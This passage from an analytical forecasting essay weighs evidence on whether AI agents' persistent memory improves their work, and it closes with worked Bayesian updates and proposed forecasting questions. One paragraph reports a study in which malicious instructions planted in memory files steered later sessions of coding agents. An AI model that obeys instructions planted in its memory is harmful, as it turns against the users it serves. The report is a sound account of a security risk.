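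There was no well-documented case of this by November 2026. That is only weak evidence that memory has little value, because a firm can copy written notes to a new model. The sign would be more informative about weight learning, since a firm can't copy an adapter to a new model the way it can copy notes. Firms also keep old models because they are cheaper, because auditors have approved them, or because staff have written instructions around their quirks. A convincing report would describe a firm that gave the new model the old one's notes, tested it, and still got worse results.

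Developers can already move memory between vendors in a basic form. Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents* reported in April 2026 that developers could export the agents' memory files. The software company Agno says that notes written by GPT-5.6 helped a smaller Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, score 96.42 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games that come without instructions. Agno gives the human baseline as 95.4. This is a vendor's claim, and the stronger model had already played the games its notes covered, but the result suggests that written memory can help a rival company's model.

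These examples show that vendors can supply portable memory, but they don't show whether customers want it. Better evidence of demand would be contracts that require a new vendor to import the old agent's memory, or firms that pay someone to convert it. But those buyers might only want to avoid depending on one supplier or to keep records for auditors. Comparing the new agent with an identical one that lacks the imported memory would help show whether the memory made it better.

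Low demand would also be hard to interpret. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* says that Claude's memory often brings in irrelevant facts, such as a user's job search in an answer about fruit flies. Customers might willingly leave such a memory behind. A firm might also refuse to import a memory because it could do harm. In *Bad Memory*, a July 2026 study that Business Standard describes, malicious instructions already in memory files affected later sessions of Claude Code and Codex, although the researchers found it difficult to get the agents to write such instructions themselves.

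### Onboarding and repeated corrections

Patel expects an AI with human-like abilities to be much easier to bring into a company than a new employee. It could read all the firm's messages and files within minutes and absorb the skills of the AI workers already there. Only absorbing those skills depends on learned memory. If vendors report that setting up an agent now takes two days instead of two weeks, the new agents may just be better at reading documents.

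It would be more useful to compare the onboarding time of a firm's first agent with that of a later one that inherits its memory. If the first took ten days to become productive and the later one took two, memory could well be the reason, though staff would also have learned how to set up an agent. Vendors don't publish onboarding times in any standard form.

AI companies publish figures on agent use. Business Standard cites an August 2026 OpenAI report that Codex produced 64 percent of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT among business customers in June. This shows that firms are giving agents more work, and so more experience to learn from, but it isn't evidence that the agents are learning from it.

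Repeated corrections come last in the table, although they are among the best measures for a firm running its own trial. The public usually gets only a vendor's statement, with no control group, that a customer now corrects its agent less often. Suppose an agent repeats an old mistake in 12 of every 100 jobs, and a new model makes half as many mistakes of every kind. Repeats then fall to six in 100 without any learning, the same drop that memory caused in the earlier example.

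Vendors could make this figure much more informative by also publishing first-time mistakes. If repeats fell by half while first-time mistakes stayed level, memory would be a likely explanation, since a better model would normally reduce both.

Patel's December 2025 essay suggests another sign, AI companies' spending on training. They pay experts and specialist firms to build exercises that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, which Patel argues would be pointless if models were about to start learning such things on the job. In September 2026 Forethought still described start-ups that build these exercises and labelling companies that hire qualified experts. But Patel grants that it is more efficient to teach common skills once than in every office, so the spending could continue even after agents become good learners.

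### Why figures on automated research don't settle it

AI companies also publish figures about how much of their own work their agents do. One example, mentioned earlier, is the fall in human interventions when Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code. These agents work in one organisation on related tasks, with expert colleagues to correct them, so memory could well be helping, but the figures can't show how much.

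Forethought's analysis helps explain why. An AI company has unrestricted access to its own research work. When an agent does something badly, the company can study the failure and create demonstrations, tests and training exercises to fix it. Suppose an agent keeps running experiments on an outdated data set. The agent may save a note about it, an engineer may add a line to the standing instructions, and the company may train the next model on corrected examples. If all three happen within a few weeks, the published figure will rise no matter which of them fixed the problem.

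A fall in interventions is also weak evidence of how much labour the company saves. METR points out that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention may take more of a person's time. To calculate how much faster research has become, the company would have to measure the time people spend writing requests, waiting for results and checking them.

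Google's Dream-RSI comes closer to isolating the value of past work. According to Business Standard, it records an agent's attempts to solve a difficult problem, then tests new search strategies against those records instead of running the agent again. Google says this cut the number of calls to the agent by a factor of up to 162 compared with one existing system. That figure is a best case and measures only efficiency. A version of Dream-RSI without the records would have been a better control than a different system.

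A company could run a more direct test by giving agents research tasks that use a technique it invented after training the model, with memory on and with memory off. Forethought argues that models understand today's standard methods well because they were trained on millions of articles and programs about them, and will be weaker at using new methods that nobody has written about. In this respect, the new technique resembles the supplier's exception in the accounts office. The agents' notes would have to come from their own work, not from a manual that a researcher had written for them.

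Outsiders also can't be sure how much warning they would get. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected a broken early version of continual learning to appear well before a good one, because companies have reasons to release improvements quickly. The products of 2026 are consistent with that. But if a company kept its best system for its own researchers, the public might notice only that better models were arriving faster.

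### Updating on several signs at once

An outsider who sees a run of encouraging announcements can easily count the same evidence twice. Simple arithmetic, here with invented numbers, helps to avoid this.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, memory will improve deployed agents by at least as much as a new model generation does. For each sign, she estimates a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the sign if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. An independent group then reports that memory gain has grown over two model generations. She puts the chance of this report at 60 percent if the claim is true and 20 percent if it is false, a ratio of 3. Later, a vendor reports that its agents improve the longer they are in use, even though the model stays the same. She puts the chance of that report at 60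 percent if the claim is true and 30 percent if it is false, a ratio of 2.

She turns her starting probability into odds, multiplies by both ratios, and turns the result back into a probability:

`odds = (0.30 / 0.70) × 3 × 2 ≈ 2.57`

`probability = 2.57 / (1 + 2.57) ≈ 72%`

This is correct only if the two reports are independent. Suppose she learns that the vendor used the same benchmark as the independent group. A flaw in the benchmark could then have produced both results. Now that she has seen the first report, she thinks the vendor's had a 60 percent chance of appearing if the claim is true and 50 percent even if it is false. The ratio drops to 1.2:

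`odds = (0.30 / 0.70) × 3 × 1.2 ≈ 1.54`

`probability = 1.54 / (1 + 1.54) ≈ 61%`

The independent group's report alone would have raised her estimate to 56 percent, so the vendor's report adds about four points instead of 16. The articles by IT之家, Qubit and Thomas likewise count as one piece of evidence, because all three cover Anthropic's November study.

She can also update when a sign fails to appear, if somebody has looked for it. If an independent group runs the test and finds no growth in memory gain, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.5, and her estimate falls from 30 to about 18 percent. But if there was only a one-in-ten chance that anyone would run the test and publish the result, hearing nothing gives a ratio of 0.94 / 0.98, and her estimate falls only to 29 percent. Most of the missing evidence in late 2026 is of this second kind, because few people were measuring the right things.

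### Forecasting questions

A related question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, is *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* It stood at 40 percent in late October 2025. To count, a breakthrough must make general language models better at learning from context while in use. It must also be a new idea, not just the result of training larger models, and a paper claiming impressive results isn't enough.

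Two fair judges could resolve the question differently, because whether an advance is "major" is a matter of opinion. The question is also about a method, not its effect on work. If ordinary upgrades made agents excellent at using notes, as Amodei's view allows, the answer could be no even though the agents had changed how offices work. Patel and Kokotajlo's forecasts about an AI video editor are closer to the effect, but someone would have to judge the editor.

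These three questions have firmer criteria:

1. On 31 December 2027, will the Continual Learning Bench leaderboard show an average gain of at least 0.40 on Task Suite 1.0, for a model released in 2027 that uses a memory method already listed in November 2026? The leaderboard is the resolution source. If it lists no model released in 2027, the question is void.
2. By 30 June 2028, will anyone publish a randomised trial in which staff accept at least 10 percentage points more of the work of agents with six months of memory than of agents without memory on the same model? Each group must contain at least 20 teams or code repositories. The margin of error must exclude zero, and the gain must be larger in the sixth month than in the second. The resolution source is the published report of the trial.
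3. By 31 December 2027, will at least two of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI document a supported way for business customers to import an agent's memory from a rival's product? Moving personal preferences between chat assistants doesn't count. The companies' developer documentation is the resolution source.

The answer to the leaderboard question will be yes only if the best gain rises by about two thirds from its November 2026 level of 0.241. Because the question is limited to the listed memory methods, that rise would have to come from models getting better at using memory.

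A yes on the trial would be the strongest evidence of the three, because the threshold is higher than the seven points GitHub reported and the gain has to grow the longer the agent is in service. A no might only mean that nobody had run such a trial, so forecasters should also estimate the chance that one gets published. The memory import question is the easiest to resolve, but a yes would be the weakest evidence, since vendors might add the feature just to win customers from each other.
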